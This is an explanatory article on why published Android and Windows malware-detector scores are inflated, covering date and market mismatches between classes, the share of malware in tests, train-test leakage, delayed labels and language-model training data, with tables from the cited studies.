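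Among apps from the same period, file size was almost useless for finding malware. Tegegn and Rubin ranked apps by size alone and obtained an average precision of 51.6%, compared with about 50% for a random order. They didn't combine malware from one period with benign apps from another, but a dataset that did could contain malware averaging 6.4 MB and benign apps averaging 30.9 MB. A model with access to file size could then use it to help distinguish malware from benign apps.

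Their study also shows that a date mismatch isn't the only reason a detector might rely on features unrelated to harm. They built a deliberately naive classifier that uses only package names, the labels under which developers group their code. Its F1 score averaged only about five points below Drebin's, and for one period it beat all six published detectors they tested. The malware and benign apps in these tests were matched by year, so a date mismatch between the classes can't explain the result. Package names may instead identify particular developers, or code that many apps share.

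A date mismatch can leave enough traces for software to detect it without any date information. In *Detecting Temporal Inconsistency in Biased Datasets for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues trained a model to recognise date mismatches in Android datasets. It did so with 98.3% accuracy on a benchmark of 78,000 apps from 2010 to 2022. Such a tool could be useful for old collections that don't give a date for each sample.

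### How small a gap is enough?

The mismatched datasets in Liu and colleagues' main experiment are an extreme case, with five full calendar years (2013 to 2017) between the older class and the newer one. Some published studies have gaps at least as wide, but in others, such as MalDozer, the dates of the two classes overlap. The year-by-year experiment suggests that a smaller gap has a smaller effect, but it does not establish that any gap is safe to ignore.

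Some evidence about short gaps comes from Windows programs. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, tried to predict when VirusTotal first received a file. They trained models on 2.3 million files that arrived between September 2023 and September 2024, and tested them on about 540,000 files, nearly all of which arrived later. Some models used standard features and others read the raw bytes.

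Given two test files, the models picked the earlier one between 45% and 53% of the time, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. Models that predicted the date directly had a median error of 163 to 216 days, not much better than always guessing the middle of the collection period.

The models' difficulty in recognising age over a few months is only weak evidence that a gap of that length between malware and benign samples may do little to raise the score. The models had to date files that were newer than almost anything in their training data, and they usually placed them within the training period. A detector in cross-validation has an easier task, because it trains on both periods and only has to tell two groups apart. The date when VirusTotal first receives a file can also be years after someone wrote it.

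Windows programs carry a much more direct sign of age than any of the Android features in the table. The file header has a field for the program's compilation date, which is one of the 2,568 standard features that Raff and Kapoor started from. If the malware and benign samples have different dates, a detector could very easily use this field to tell them apart.

The compile-date field is often wrong, however, and the errors differ between the two classes. The median benign file had a compile date 204 days before VirusTotal first received it, while the median malicious file had one 3,157 days before, or more than eight years. Both classes came from the same collection period, so malware can look older than benign software even in a dataset whose collection dates match. A detector that uses this difference may be relying on a real property of Windows malware, and it would keep working as long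 as new malware carried such old dates.

### What the experiments leave open

Liu and colleagues tested their detectors either by cross-validation or on the reversed dataset, never with all the training apps older than all the test apps. Their matched scores of 0.924 to 0.954 avoid the date mismatch between classes, but the detectors still trained on some apps newer than those they were tested on, so the scores are probably still higher than a user would see.

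They also didn't test the case that matters most in practice, in which a detector trained on old malware and new benign apps has to detect new malware. The worked example suggests that such a detector would miss much of it. The reversal test fits this, since Drebin caught only 4.9% of the malware from 2018–2020 after the same kind of training. But that test paired the new malware with old benign apps, so it doesn't measure accuracy on a current phone.

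The copies of the detectors weren't exact either. Fan and colleagues' list of 296 features wasn't public, so Liu and colleagues used XMal's list instead. The XMal paper describes 158 features, but only 154 had been published. These changes could shift the scores a little, though they would hardly explain why the same model does so much better when only the dates of its samples change. The source of the apps is a more serious rival explanation, since AndroZoo draws on several app markets and Liu and colleagues didn't hold the market constant when they changed the years.

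## Is it the date, the source of the samples or the share of malware that raises the score?

All three can raise the score, and a single study can have all three problems. In the six studies with known date mismatches, the benign apps came from Google Play and the malware from research collections, so the classes differed in source as well as in age. Some studies also test on a much larger share of malware than a phone user would encounter.

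The effect of the malware share is easy to separate from the other two, because it follows from arithmetic and a researcher can hold the share constant. Date and source are harder to separate, because the experiments that changed the source did not control the dates, and Liu and colleagues did not report controlling the source when they changed the dates.

### What an app reveals about its market

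Android users get apps from Google Play and from many other markets, especially in China. *Beyond Google Play* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared more than six million apps from Google Play and 16 Chinese markets. Many of the differences were unrelated to whether an app was harmful. About 17% of the apps in the Chinese markets contained code from the messaging service WeChat, and more than 10% contained code from the payment service Alipay. One market, 360, required developers to run their apps through its own obfuscation tool before uploading them, which made the code harder to read. A detector could use traces like these to recognise where an app came from.

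The malware also differs between markets. The Kuguo family made up 12.7% of the malware in the Chinese markets but only 0.6% on Google Play, where Airpush and Revmob accounted for about 45%. So when a detector does badly on apps from a new market, the cause may be malware unlike what it was trained on, as well as the loss of clues about origin.

Researchers can mismatch their sources by accident, even when they sample from a single archive. Arp, Quiring and colleagues found that a random app from AndroZoo has a roughly 80% chance of coming from Google Play, while a random app with at least ten VirusTotal detections has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese market. Random sampling from AndroZoo can therefore pair benign apps from Google Play with malware from Chinese markets.

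### The same benign apps with different malware

Arp, Quiring and colleagues measured the effect with two datasets that shared the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. One also had 1,000 malware samples from the Chinese markets Anzhi and AppChina, and the other had 1,000 malware samples from Google Play. At least ten antivirus engines had flagged each malware sample. The researchers trained a linear support vector machine on each dataset, once with Drebin's features and once with those of Opseqs, another published detector.

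| Features | Malware from | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Chinese markets | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| Drebin | Google Play | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.846 | 0.886 |
| Opseqs | Chinese markets | 0.972 | 0.822 | 0.883 | 0.851 |
| Opseqs | Google Play | 0.948 | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.722 |

With Drebin's features, the model missed 3.6% of the Chinese malware but 15.4% of the Google Play malware. Accuracy changed little because ten of every eleven apps were benign.

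The address play.google.com was among the five features that contributed most to classifying an app as benign. This is probably because apps sold on Google Play link to their own pages there, for instance to ask for a rating. Such a link doesn't indicate whether an app is harmful.

Losing such clues may not account for the whole drop. Malware on Google Play has already got past Google's checks, so it may be harder to detect than malware from Anzhi or AppChina. The experiment can't rule this out, because it used different malware but the same benign apps each time. Arp, Quiring and colleagues also deliberately ignored dates, so some of the drop could come from the age of the samples.

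### Exchanging the markets

Chow and colleagues ran a fuller experiment, in which the source of both classes changed. They took 15,000 benign apps and 15,000 malware samples from Google Play, and the same numbers from AndroZoo's other markets combined. Each training set had 10,000 apps per class, and each test set had 4,500 benign apps and 500 malware samples. They drew three datasets for every combination of markets and averaged the F1 scores. These are the results for Drebin:

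| Training benign apps | Training malware | Test benign apps | Test malware | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 |
| Other markets | Other markets | Other markets | Other markets | 0.658 |
| Google Play | Other markets | Google Play | Other markets | 0.899 |
| Other markets | Google Play | Other markets | Google Play | 0.829 |
| Google Play | Google Play | Other markets | Other markets | 0.265 |
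| Other markets | Other markets | Google Play | Google Play | 0.415 |
| Google Play | Other markets | Other markets | Google Play | 0.082 |
| Other markets | Google Play | Google Play | Other markets | 0.142 |

The top four rows use the same markets for training and testing. Drebin's F1 averaged 0.72 when malware and benign apps shared a source and 0.86 when they didn't. The other four detectors' F1 rose by between about 0.10 and 0.22. Google Play malware being harder to detect can't explain these gaps, because it appears in one of the two rows with a shared source and one of the two with different sources.

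When Chow and colleagues swapped the markets at test time, Drebin's F1 fell from 0.899 to 0.082. This looks very similar to what happened when Liu and colleagues reversed the dates and reported F1 scores of 0.054 and 0.037. In both experiments, a model that had scored well on mismatched data failed when the mismatch was reversed.

The evidence that verdicts reversed is stronger for dates than for markets, because accuracy fell far below 50% in the date test. Chow and colleagues report only F1 for the exchanged markets, and a detector that flagged almost nothing would also have an F1 near zero.

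However, their experiment includes a control that the date experiment lacks. In two rows of the table, Drebin was trained on both classes from one source and tested on both classes from the other. Its F1 averaged 0.34, compared with 0.11 when the two classes swapped markets between training and testing. An unfamiliar market therefore lowers F1 a lot by itself, and reversing the association between market and class lowers it further. By analogy, concept drift and the reversed association between date and class probably both lowered the score in the date experiment.

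*Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (2025) recommends taking all the data from one market, while *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) considers several markets essential for a representative dataset. Chow and colleagues' results suggest that using several markets is fine as long as each supplies the same share of both classes. When trained on an even mix, Drebin scored 0.740 on Google Play and 0.659 on the other markets, close to the 0.776 and 0.658 it reached when trained on each source alone. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each market, since a combined score mostly reflects whichever market supplies more apps.

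### Markets also differ in age

Apps from different markets can differ in date even if a researcher downloads them all on the same day. Wang and colleagues found that 95.4% of the apps on Google Play were at the newest version available in any of the markets they studied. In the Baidu and Lenovo markets, more than 39% of the apps may have been out of date.

Old malware also stays longer in some markets than in others. About eight months after their first download, Wang and colleagues checked how much of the likely malware was still available. Google Play had removed 84% of it, and the Chinese market PC Online had removed 0.01%.

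Malware from a market that rarely removes anything will probably be older, on average, than malware from Google Play, so the results of the market experiments may partly reflect age. Chow and colleagues had too few samples per period to test in date order, and they don't report matching the dates of the samples from the two sources.

### What the share of malware does to F1

In a test of 1,000 apps of which 10% are malware, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% would catch 80 of the 100 malware samples and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 benign apps. Its precision would be 80 / 125 = 0.64, and its F1 score would be 0.71.

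If 90% of the 1,000 apps are malware, the same detector catches 720 of 900 and wrongly flags 5 of 100. Precision rises to 720 / 725 = 0.99 and F1 to 0.89. The detector has not improved. The scores rise because the test includes fewer benign apps that it could wrongly flag.

For a malware share π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

F1 = 2πR / (πR + π + (1 − π)F)

| Malware in the test | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
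|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 6% | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Accuracy moves in the opposite direction here, because this detector is better at recognising benign apps than malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues confirmed the pattern on real apps by removing benign apps from a test set step by step and keeping all the malware. Recall stayed constant, while precision and F1 rose.

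The share of malware in the training data changes the detector itself. A model trained on a higher share of malware flags more apps, which raises recall and lowers precision. In cross-validation, MaMaDroid, a detector that models the order in which an app calls system functions, had an F1 of 0.83 with 10% malware in both training and test data, and 0.97 with 90% in both. Its original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on a dataset that was 86% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues attribute most of the gap between that figure and their own to the share of malware.

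A large share of malware can also hide the effect of dates. With 10% malware in the training and test data, Drebin's F1 was 0.77 when the benign apps came from a different period and 0.58 when both classes were in date order. With 90% malware, F1 was 0.94 in both cases. Flagging every app as malware would have scored 0.95 on that test, so there was almost no room for a difference to show.

The balanced datasets of Liu and colleagues probably understate the date effect for a similar reason. On those datasets, Drebin's F1 was 0.92 to 0.95 with matching dates and 0.99 with mismatched dates. If 10% of the test samples were malware, its F1 would be 0.70 to 0.79 with matching dates and 0.96 to 0.97 with mismatched dates. This calculation derives the false-positive rates from the published precision and recall, and assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the share of malware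 changes.

The share of malware can't have produced the date effect or the source effect, though, because Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of malicious and benign samples throughout their main experiment, and the comparisons between markets also kept the proportions fixed.

### How much Android malware is there?

Nobody has a firm figure. Pendlebury and colleagues collected four estimates in 2019:

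- about 6% of apps, from a large company in the industry that they don't name;
- about 8%, from a measurement study called AndRadar;
- 6–10%, from Google's Android security report for 2017;
- 18.8%, from AndroZoo's own records.

They settled on 10% malware for their experiments. Kan and colleagues kept that figure in the extended study, although malware's share of AndroZoo had fallen to 16.3% by 2023. They warned against treating 10% as a universal benchmark. *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* uses 6%, or 300 malware samples in every batch of 5,000 apps.

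Much of the disagreement over the share of malware comes from differences in which app markets are studied and how malware is defined. Wang and colleagues report the share of apps in each market that reached each of three VirusTotal thresholds.

| Market | At least 1 detection | At least 10 | At least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 17.03% | 2.09% | 0.32% |
| Huawei | 57.48% | 4.71% | 0.57% |
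| Tencent Myapp | 34.15% | 11.16% | 3.45% |
| PC Online | 55.93% | 24.01% | 8.37% |

Chow and colleagues sampled apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023 without fixing the proportion of malware. Only 0.78% were malware, even at a threshold of two detections. That is lower than any of the four estimates from 2019. They say that a 10% share may no longer be valid, and that finding the true share would take help from industry.

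Outside Google Play, the number of malicious apps seems to be growing quickly. Google reports that its built-in scanner, Play Protect, identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from other sources in 2025. According to the news site heise online, the count was 13 million in 2024 and 5 million in 2023. We can't calculate the share of malware from these counts without knowing how many different apps were scanned. Some of the growth could come from better scanning.

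The share of malware that a detector on a phone encounters can't be worked out from the apps on offer alone, because people install some apps far more often than others. Arp, Quiring and colleagues note that the chance of installing malware is usually much lower than experiments assume. Not knowing the share leaves the example detector's F1 very uncertain, since it is 0.24 if 1% of apps are malware and 0.79 if 19% are.

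### Did the date experiment change only the dates?

Liu and colleagues say that only the dates differ between their matched and mismatched datasets. But they chose apps at random within each class and year, so the mix of markets could differ too.

Their matched datasets probably had a source mismatch already. Chow and colleagues found that 95% of the benign apps in AndroZoo were on Google Play, compared with 29.5% of the malware. If the random samples followed this pattern, the difference in source may have raised Drebin's accuracy even when the dates matched. But a source difference that stayed the same in every dataset can't explain why accuracy was higher still when the dates didn't match.

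A difference in sources that changed from year to year might raise the score. Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *AndroZoo*, report that the archive usually gained two to four million app files a year, but fewer than half a million in 2017, and that Anzhi, one of the largest Chinese markets, has since closed. HiApk, another Chinese market, shut down at the end of 2017. These facts concern when the archive collected apps, which isn't always when developers built them. Still, the mix of markets probably differs between apps from 2010 and apps from 2020.

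The design of the experiment limits how much the apps' markets could affect the result. If nearly all the benign apps in both periods came from Google Play, any difference in market would depend only on the malware. Each group of malware appears in one matched and one mismatched dataset, so its market should raise the matched and mismatched averages by about the same amount. The market could explain the result only if the benign apps had also changed markets, in a way that made them resemble the malware of their own period more than that of the other. No source gives the market mix by class and year, so this argument is an inference, but it makes the market an unlikely explanation for most of the effect.

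The features support the same conclusion. A newly added permission indicates an app's age whichever market the app came from. The Google ads component could also partly indicate source, because Google's advertising service had about 90% of the ad market on Google Play, while Chinese apps used a wider range of services. But Drebin treated the component as a sign of malware when the malware was new and the benign apps were old, which is hard to explain if the component mainly identified apps from Google Play.

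Researchers could now run a cleaner experiment by rebuilding the matched and mismatched datasets from Google Play apps alone, which would hold the market constant while the dates changed. This is possible because Alecci and colleagues have added Google's own upload dates, which go back to January 2010, to AndroZoo. There should be enough recent malware, since Chow and colleagues assembled 19,645 samples from Google Play for 2021 to 2023, but finding enough from 2010 to 2012 may be harder.

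## How does training on later samples raise the score?

Shuffling a dataset before splitting it can inflate the score even when all the apps come from a single market and the malware and benign apps cover the same dates. The model can then learn about malware that nobody had seen when the older test apps came out. According to *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations* (2018), this is why cross-validation greatly inflates the scores of malware detectors. Kan and colleagues say that earlier research, including some of their own, tested detectors under unrealistic conditions.

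Information from later dates can reach the detector through the training samples, copies of the same app, the choice of features and settings, and the labels.

### Families that did not exist yet

Suppose a malware family first appears in June 2016 and has 100 samples by the end of 2018. A researcher collects apps from 2014 to 2018 and runs ten-fold cross-validation. Each of the ten parts gets about ten samples from the family, so the model always trains on about 90 of them, even when it is tested on the first ones. A real detector would have had none to train on when those first samples appeared.

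Small families also end up on both sides of a random split. If a family has n samples, the chance that a given test sample has no relative in the nine training parts is about 0.1^(n−1). That is 10% for a family of two, 1% for a family of three and 0.1% for a family of four.

The effect on the score depends on how common new families are and how much harder they are to detect. If a share q of the test malware belongs to families that are missing from the training data,

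recall = (1 − q) × R_known + q × R_new

where R_known and R_new are the detector's recall on known and new families. A random split brings q close to zero.

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) measured how often a detector missed each kind of Windows malware. They trained the detector, which is made of many small decision trees, on files that first appeared by September 2019 and tested it on files from each of the next twelve months. The table shows the results for five of those months.

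| Test month | Share of malware from new families | Missed, known families | Missed, new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 50.3% |
| January 2020 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 34.4% |
| May 2020 | 12.7% | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| July 2020 | 23.2% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| September 2020 | 15.1% | 15.3% | 27.0% |

In October 2019 the detector missed half of the malware from new families. But these families made up little of the malware, so they lowered overall recall by only 1.6 percentage points, from 96.4% to 94.8%. By September 2020 the detector was missing about 17% of all malware, and roughly three quarters of those misses came from families it had trained on.

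New malware families appear over time, and known families also change, which makes their old samples a worse guide to their new ones. A random split hides both effects because it trains the model on samples of new families and later variants of old ones.

### A random sample against a single month

Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues published an early measurement on Android apps in *Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection for Android Applications* (2014). They presented the work at a conference in 2015 as *Are Your Training Datasets Yet Relevant?*

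The dataset contained about 206,000 apps, mostly from Google Play and the Chinese market AppChina, each dated by the time stamp on its compiled code. The dates ranged from August 2011 to August 2013. The features were basic blocks, which are stretches of code that always run from beginning to end. The model was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

Allix and colleagues trained one model on apps from a single month and another on a random sample from the whole two years, with the same numbers of malware and benign apps. They tested both models month by month and repeated this with different starting months.

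With the random sample, precision and recall stayed between 0.5 and 0.85, and F1 was roughly stable over time. With the single month, the scores dropped considerably as the time between the training apps and the test apps grew. Allix and colleagues plotted these results as curves and did not give a single figure for the difference.

Most of the drop was in recall. Precision, averaged over the different training months, stayed at around 0.8, so the models' alarms remained fairly reliable, but the models missed more and more of the newer malware. Allix and colleagues explain this by "lineages", groups of malware that share behaviour or code. A random sample from two years contains many lineages, including some that should have been new to the detector at test time.

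To check whether later samples are simply better training data, Allix and colleagues trained on each month's apps and tested on earlier months. Scores fell as the gap between the months grew, as they did when testing on later months. The random sample seems to do well because it contains apps from shortly before, during and shortly after every test month.

A real detector can have some of that advantage if its owner often retrains it on recent apps. The comparison with a single old month therefore probably exaggerates how much a well-maintained detector's score would fall.

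### Copies of the same app

Malware authors often release many slightly altered copies of one app within a short time. If ten copies appear in the same week, a random split will almost certainly put some in the training data and others in the test data. A split by date keeps the ten together unless the cut falls within that week.

Splitting by date doesn't remove every copy, though, because people also reissue old apps months or years later. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these copies raise scores in datasets already in date order.

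Their definition of leakage depends on what the model receives. For a model that uses a list of features, a test app is leaked if its feature vector (the row of zeros and ones that represents it) is identical to that of a training app. The two apps may be different files, but the model receives the same input for both.

Some detectors instead represent an app as a control-flow graph. Its nodes are API calls (calls to functions that Android provides to apps), and its links show the order in which they can run. A neural network condenses the graph into a list of numbers called an embedding. For these detectors, a test app is leaked if its embedding is nearly identical to that of a training app. The measure is cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical):

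similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cut-off varied between test periods but was always very close to 1, for example 0.9998.

Liu, Caragea and colleagues first re-ran a 2023 study by Chen, Ding and Wagner, whose detector retrains every month on a small number of newly labelled apps. Between 10% and 40% of each month's test apps were leaked. They then examined their own comparison of a random forest with a graph neural network on Google Play apps from 2018 to 2021, where leaked apps often made up more than half of the test data.

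They removed the leaked apps from the tests without retraining the models. Removing apps also changes the share of malware in the tests, so they reported balanced accuracy alongside F1. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign apps correctly classified, so it doesn't depend on how much of the test is malware.

| Detector | Test apps from | F1, all apps | F1, leaked apps removed | Balanced accuracy, all apps | Balanced accuracy, leaked apps removed |
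|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Ding and Wagner | 2013–2018 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Linear support vector machine | 2013–2018 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Chen, Ding and Wagner | 2020–2021 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Linear support vector machine | 2020–2021 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Random forest | eight periods up to 2021 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Graph neural network | eight periods up to 2021 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

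The first four rows are for detectors that received 50 new labels a month, and the last two are averages over the eight test periods.

Removing the leaked apps from the tests changed how some detectors compared. On apps from 2020–2021, the lead of Chen, Ding and Wagner's method over the support vector machine shrank from 15.9 F1 points to 2.6. The random forest beat the graph network in all eight periods on the full tests, but lost to it in seven of them after the removal. On average, the random forest missed 14% of all the malware but 64% of the malware that had no copy in the training data.

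A detector in use will also have to classify copies of apps it has trained on, so training on a copy of an old app is not a mistake in the way that training on later samples is. Liu, Caragea and colleagues therefore keep the two problems separate. They argue that the lower scores are still more informative, because other tools can recognise known malware by its signature, and a learned model is mainly useful for malware that is not yet known.

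They tested this argument with a detector that first looks for matching apps in the training data and copies their majority label. It uses the learned model only if there is no match. With this arrangement, the graph network beat the random forest on the full test data as well.

I find no reason in the design to read the lower scores as the true accuracy of these detectors, however.

Two different apps can have the same feature vector but different signatures, especially in the 2013–2018 data, which had only 1,159 features. A detector may therefore catch such an app when a signature scanner could not.

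Removing duplicates before the split helps only partly. Tegegn and Rubin kept just the latest version of each app, identified by package name. This removes earlier versions of an app, but not copies its author released under a new package name.

### Features and settings chosen with later data

Researchers often reduce a very large set of features to the few thousand that best separate malware from benign apps. If they select these features using the whole dataset, they use the labels of the test apps, even if the model trains only on older apps.

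Suppose a network address appears in three malware samples from 2014 and in thousands from 2018. A researcher choosing features from the 2014 apps alone would probably drop the address as too rare. If the researcher chose from all the apps from 2014 to 2018, they would keep it, and a model trained on the 2014 apps would then have a feature that is very useful for detecting malware from 2018.

With a linear model such as Drebin, the address has no effect if it appears in no training app, because its weight stays at zero. The benefit comes from features that were rare in the training period and became common later. Allix and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their 5,000 features only from the training apps.

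Settings such as the threshold *t* can carry the same kind of information. If a researcher tries twenty thresholds on the test apps and reports the best F1, the chosen threshold partly fits those apps. Tegegn and Rubin treat this as a separate fault from training on later samples, since it can happen whatever the dates are.

The usual remedy is to choose settings on data that are not used for the final score. Chen, Ding and Wagner set aside the six months between their first training year and their test period. Saul and colleagues used October 2019 but also included that month among the twelve in their results. The other eleven months came later, so any effect on the average is probably small.

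### Labels that nobody had yet

A training sample can be older than every test sample and still carry a label that was assigned after the test samples appeared. Antivirus companies try hard to avoid false alarms, so an engine often lets a new malicious file through until the company has analysed it and updated the product. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which 66% of malware was caught within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month.

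The number of VirusTotal detections for a file tends to rise over time. Among files with several scans in Miller and colleagues' data, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while 0.25% lost five or more. Of the roughly 68,000 files that no engine flagged at first, about one in ten turned out to be malware.

Because of these delays, a new malicious file may have no detections this week and enter the training data as benign. The model then learns that similar files are harmless and may miss a variant that appears next week. A researcher who looks up the labels a year later will train on the same file labeled as malware, and that model will probably catch the variant.

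Miller and colleagues measured the effect on 1.1 million Windows files that people submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. In early 2015, at least eight months after the collection ended, they re-scanned the files that had fewer than ten detections. They labelled a file malware if four or more of 32 engines flagged it, and used these final labels as the correct answers in every test.

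The detector was a logistic regression, which adds up feature weights much as Drebin does. Besides cross-validating it, Miller and colleagues retrained it every week on all earlier files and tested it on the following week's files. The table gives the share of malware the detector caught with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 0.5% or 1% of benign files.

| Order of samples | Labels used for training | Caught at 0.5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
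|---|---|---|---|
| Random (cross-validation) | Final | 92% | 92% |
| By date | Final | 91% | 92% |
| By date | Available at the time | 72% | 76% |

Putting the samples in date order made almost no difference by itself. Restricting the training labels to those available at the time lowered detection by 19 percentage points.

The small effect of sample order is compatible with Allix and colleagues' results because the two tests involved very different time gaps between training and test samples. Miller and colleagues' training data were never more than about a week out of date, and with final labels they included correct answers for nearly all the malware that had appeared so far. Allix and colleagues tested models whose training apps were up to two years older than the test apps.

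The 72% may be somewhat too low for a company that re-scans its files regularly. VirusTotal scanned a file again only when somebody resubmitted it, so some training labels were older than they needed to be. Miller and colleagues therefore ran a version of the test in which every file got its final label after a fixed delay. At 1% false alarms, detection was 80% with a four-week delay and 84% with a one-week delay, still well below 92%. These figures are optimistic, because some malware stays undetected for longer than these delays.

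Expert labels recover much of the loss. Miller and colleagues simulated a reviewer by revealing the final labels of about 80 files a day, chosen from suspicious-looking files that no engine had flagged. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, detection rose from 72% to 89%. It was 82% when the simulated reviewer recognised 90% of the malware and mislabelled 5% of the benign files as malware.

A detector can't easily replace the missing labels with its own verdicts. Allix and colleagues tried this by labelling one month of apps with antivirus engines and then training each later model on the verdicts of earlier ones. When each model trained only on the previous month's verdicts, precision held up but recall fell steadily. When each model trained on the accumulated verdicts of all earlier months, recall stayed near the original model's but precision declined.

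Late labels remain common even in careful work. Tegegn and Rubin put their samples in date order but labelled all of them from VirusTotal results as of January 2025. Their earliest model was trained on apps from 2011 and 2012, so its labels were more than a decade newer than the apps. They chose recent results because these are more accurate, which is a good reason to use them for the test data. In the training data, however, recent results give the model information that no detector had at the time.

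### Language models trained after the test period

A detector built on a pretrained language model has a second set of training data, the text and code the language model was trained on. If those data are newer than the test samples, the detector may have information about the test malware even when every sample in its own training set is older.

Trident has this problem. It combines the decision trees described above with rules generated by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini is given a report of what a malicious program did in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious files, and generates rules that describe the suspicious behaviour. Saul and colleagues kept the 8,648 rules that worked and raised no false alarms on 7,006 benign files. When the rules and the decision trees disagree about a program, Gemini also classifies it.

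Trident reached an F1 of 0.982, compared with 0.966 for the decision trees alone, and its scores held steady over the year. But the test files date from October 2019 to September 2020, while Gemini's training data run to January 2025. Saul and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini could have been trained on the samples or even have memorised them. Its training data could also have included later descriptions of the same malware families, which would make the rules look more resistant to concept drift than they are.

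To check, they gathered 4,896 malware samples first seen in 2026, used 4,307 of them to write new rules and tested the rules on the other 589. The rules caught 93.9% of the test malware, close to the 94.2% detection rate on the older data. This is fairly good evidence that Gemini can write useful rules for malware it has never seen.

The check included no new benign files, so it did not measure false alarms on current software. It covered only the rules and not Gemini's own verdicts, where memorised samples would probably help most. Saul and colleagues also don't report ordering the 2026 samples by date, so the rules may have come partly from malware newer than the test samples. The two recall figures are hard to compare because the original test covered a full year after the training period.

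The same question applies to *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026), which uses a pretrained model, Qwen3-Embedding, to turn each function of a Windows program into a list of numbers, then searches a database of known programs for similar functions. It reached an F1 of about 0.96 on 40,814 programs. A clean test would need programs newer than Qwen3-Embedding's training data. Any leak may be weaker here than in Trident, because an embedding model can train on a piece of code without learning that it is malicious.

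## What do detectors score when they are tested in date order?

Detectors score much lower when every training app is older than every test app. In the original TESSERACT study, Drebin's F1 fell from 0.91 in cross-validation to 0.58 in date order, and MaMaDroid's fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Part of each drop comes from concept drift, which would also affect users. The rest comes from losing an advantage that a random split gives the model from the start.

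### Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016

Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, dated January 2014 to December 2016, of which 12,735 were malware. They kept the share of malware between 8% and 12% in every month, so changes in that share could hardly affect the F1 score. They included no apps from after 2016, partly because antivirus labels take about a year to settle.

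Pendlebury and colleagues rebuilt Drebin from its published description and ran MaMaDroid using its creators' code. In the date-order test, they trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and had them classify apps from 2015 and 2016 without retraining. They also tried the reverse order.

| Test | Training apps from | Test apps from | Drebin F1 | MaMaDroid F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 2014–2016 | 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
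| Reverse order | 2016 | 2014–2015 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Date order | 2014 | 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The reverse-order test helps isolate the value of later samples. In both single-direction tests, the model trains on one year and classifies apps from the two years just before or after it, so the gaps are equally long. Drebin still scored 18 points higher when the test apps were older than the training apps. Pendlebury and colleagues attribute this to malware families that the model already knew from later samples. This comparison can't rule out that apps from 2014 and 2015 are also easier to classify than apps from 2016.

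Most errors in the date-ordered tests were missed malware. Over the two years, Drebin missed 3,851 malware samples and raised 965 false alarms. MaMaDroid raised only 274 false alarms but missed 5,689 samples, about four fifths of the malware in the test.

As with mismatched dates, a high share of malware would have hidden nearly all of this drop in F1. With 90% malware in both training and test data, Drebin's F1 fell from 0.98 in cross-validation to 0.94 in date order, and MaMaDroid's fell from 0.97 to 0.96.

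### Why the ranking changed

Pendlebury and colleagues compared MaMaDroid with Drebin and with a neural network, later known as DeepDrebin, that uses Drebin's features. Of the best scores reported in the detectors' original papers, MaMaDroid's was the highest. In cross-validation with 10% malware, however, MaMaDroid scored lowest, and the other two scored about the same.

DeepDrebin scored highest when the detectors were tested in date order. Its AUT (area under time, here the average of its monthly F1 scores over 24 months) was 0.64, compared with 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid's earlier lead had come from the unrealistic share of malware, and the random split had hidden how quickly each detector went out of date.

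Pendlebury and colleagues suggest why the detectors declined at different rates but say their explanations need more study. The call patterns that MaMaDroid learned from 2014 data may soon have stopped distinguishing malware from benign apps. Drebin's linear model tends to rely heavily on a few features that work well on the training data but may later become obsolete. DeepDrebin combines the same features into an internal representation, which seems to have stayed useful for longer in these tests.

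The balance between false alarms and missed malware also affected the ranking. Pendlebury and colleagues varied the share of malware in the training data and kept the test data at 10% malware. They chose the best share using only the last four months of 2014, so the choice used no information from the test period.

| Detector | AUT, 10% malware in training | Chosen share | AUT, chosen share |
|---|---|---|---|
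| Drebin | 0.58 | 25% | 0.62 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.32 | 50% | 0.53 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.64 | 25% | 0.65 |

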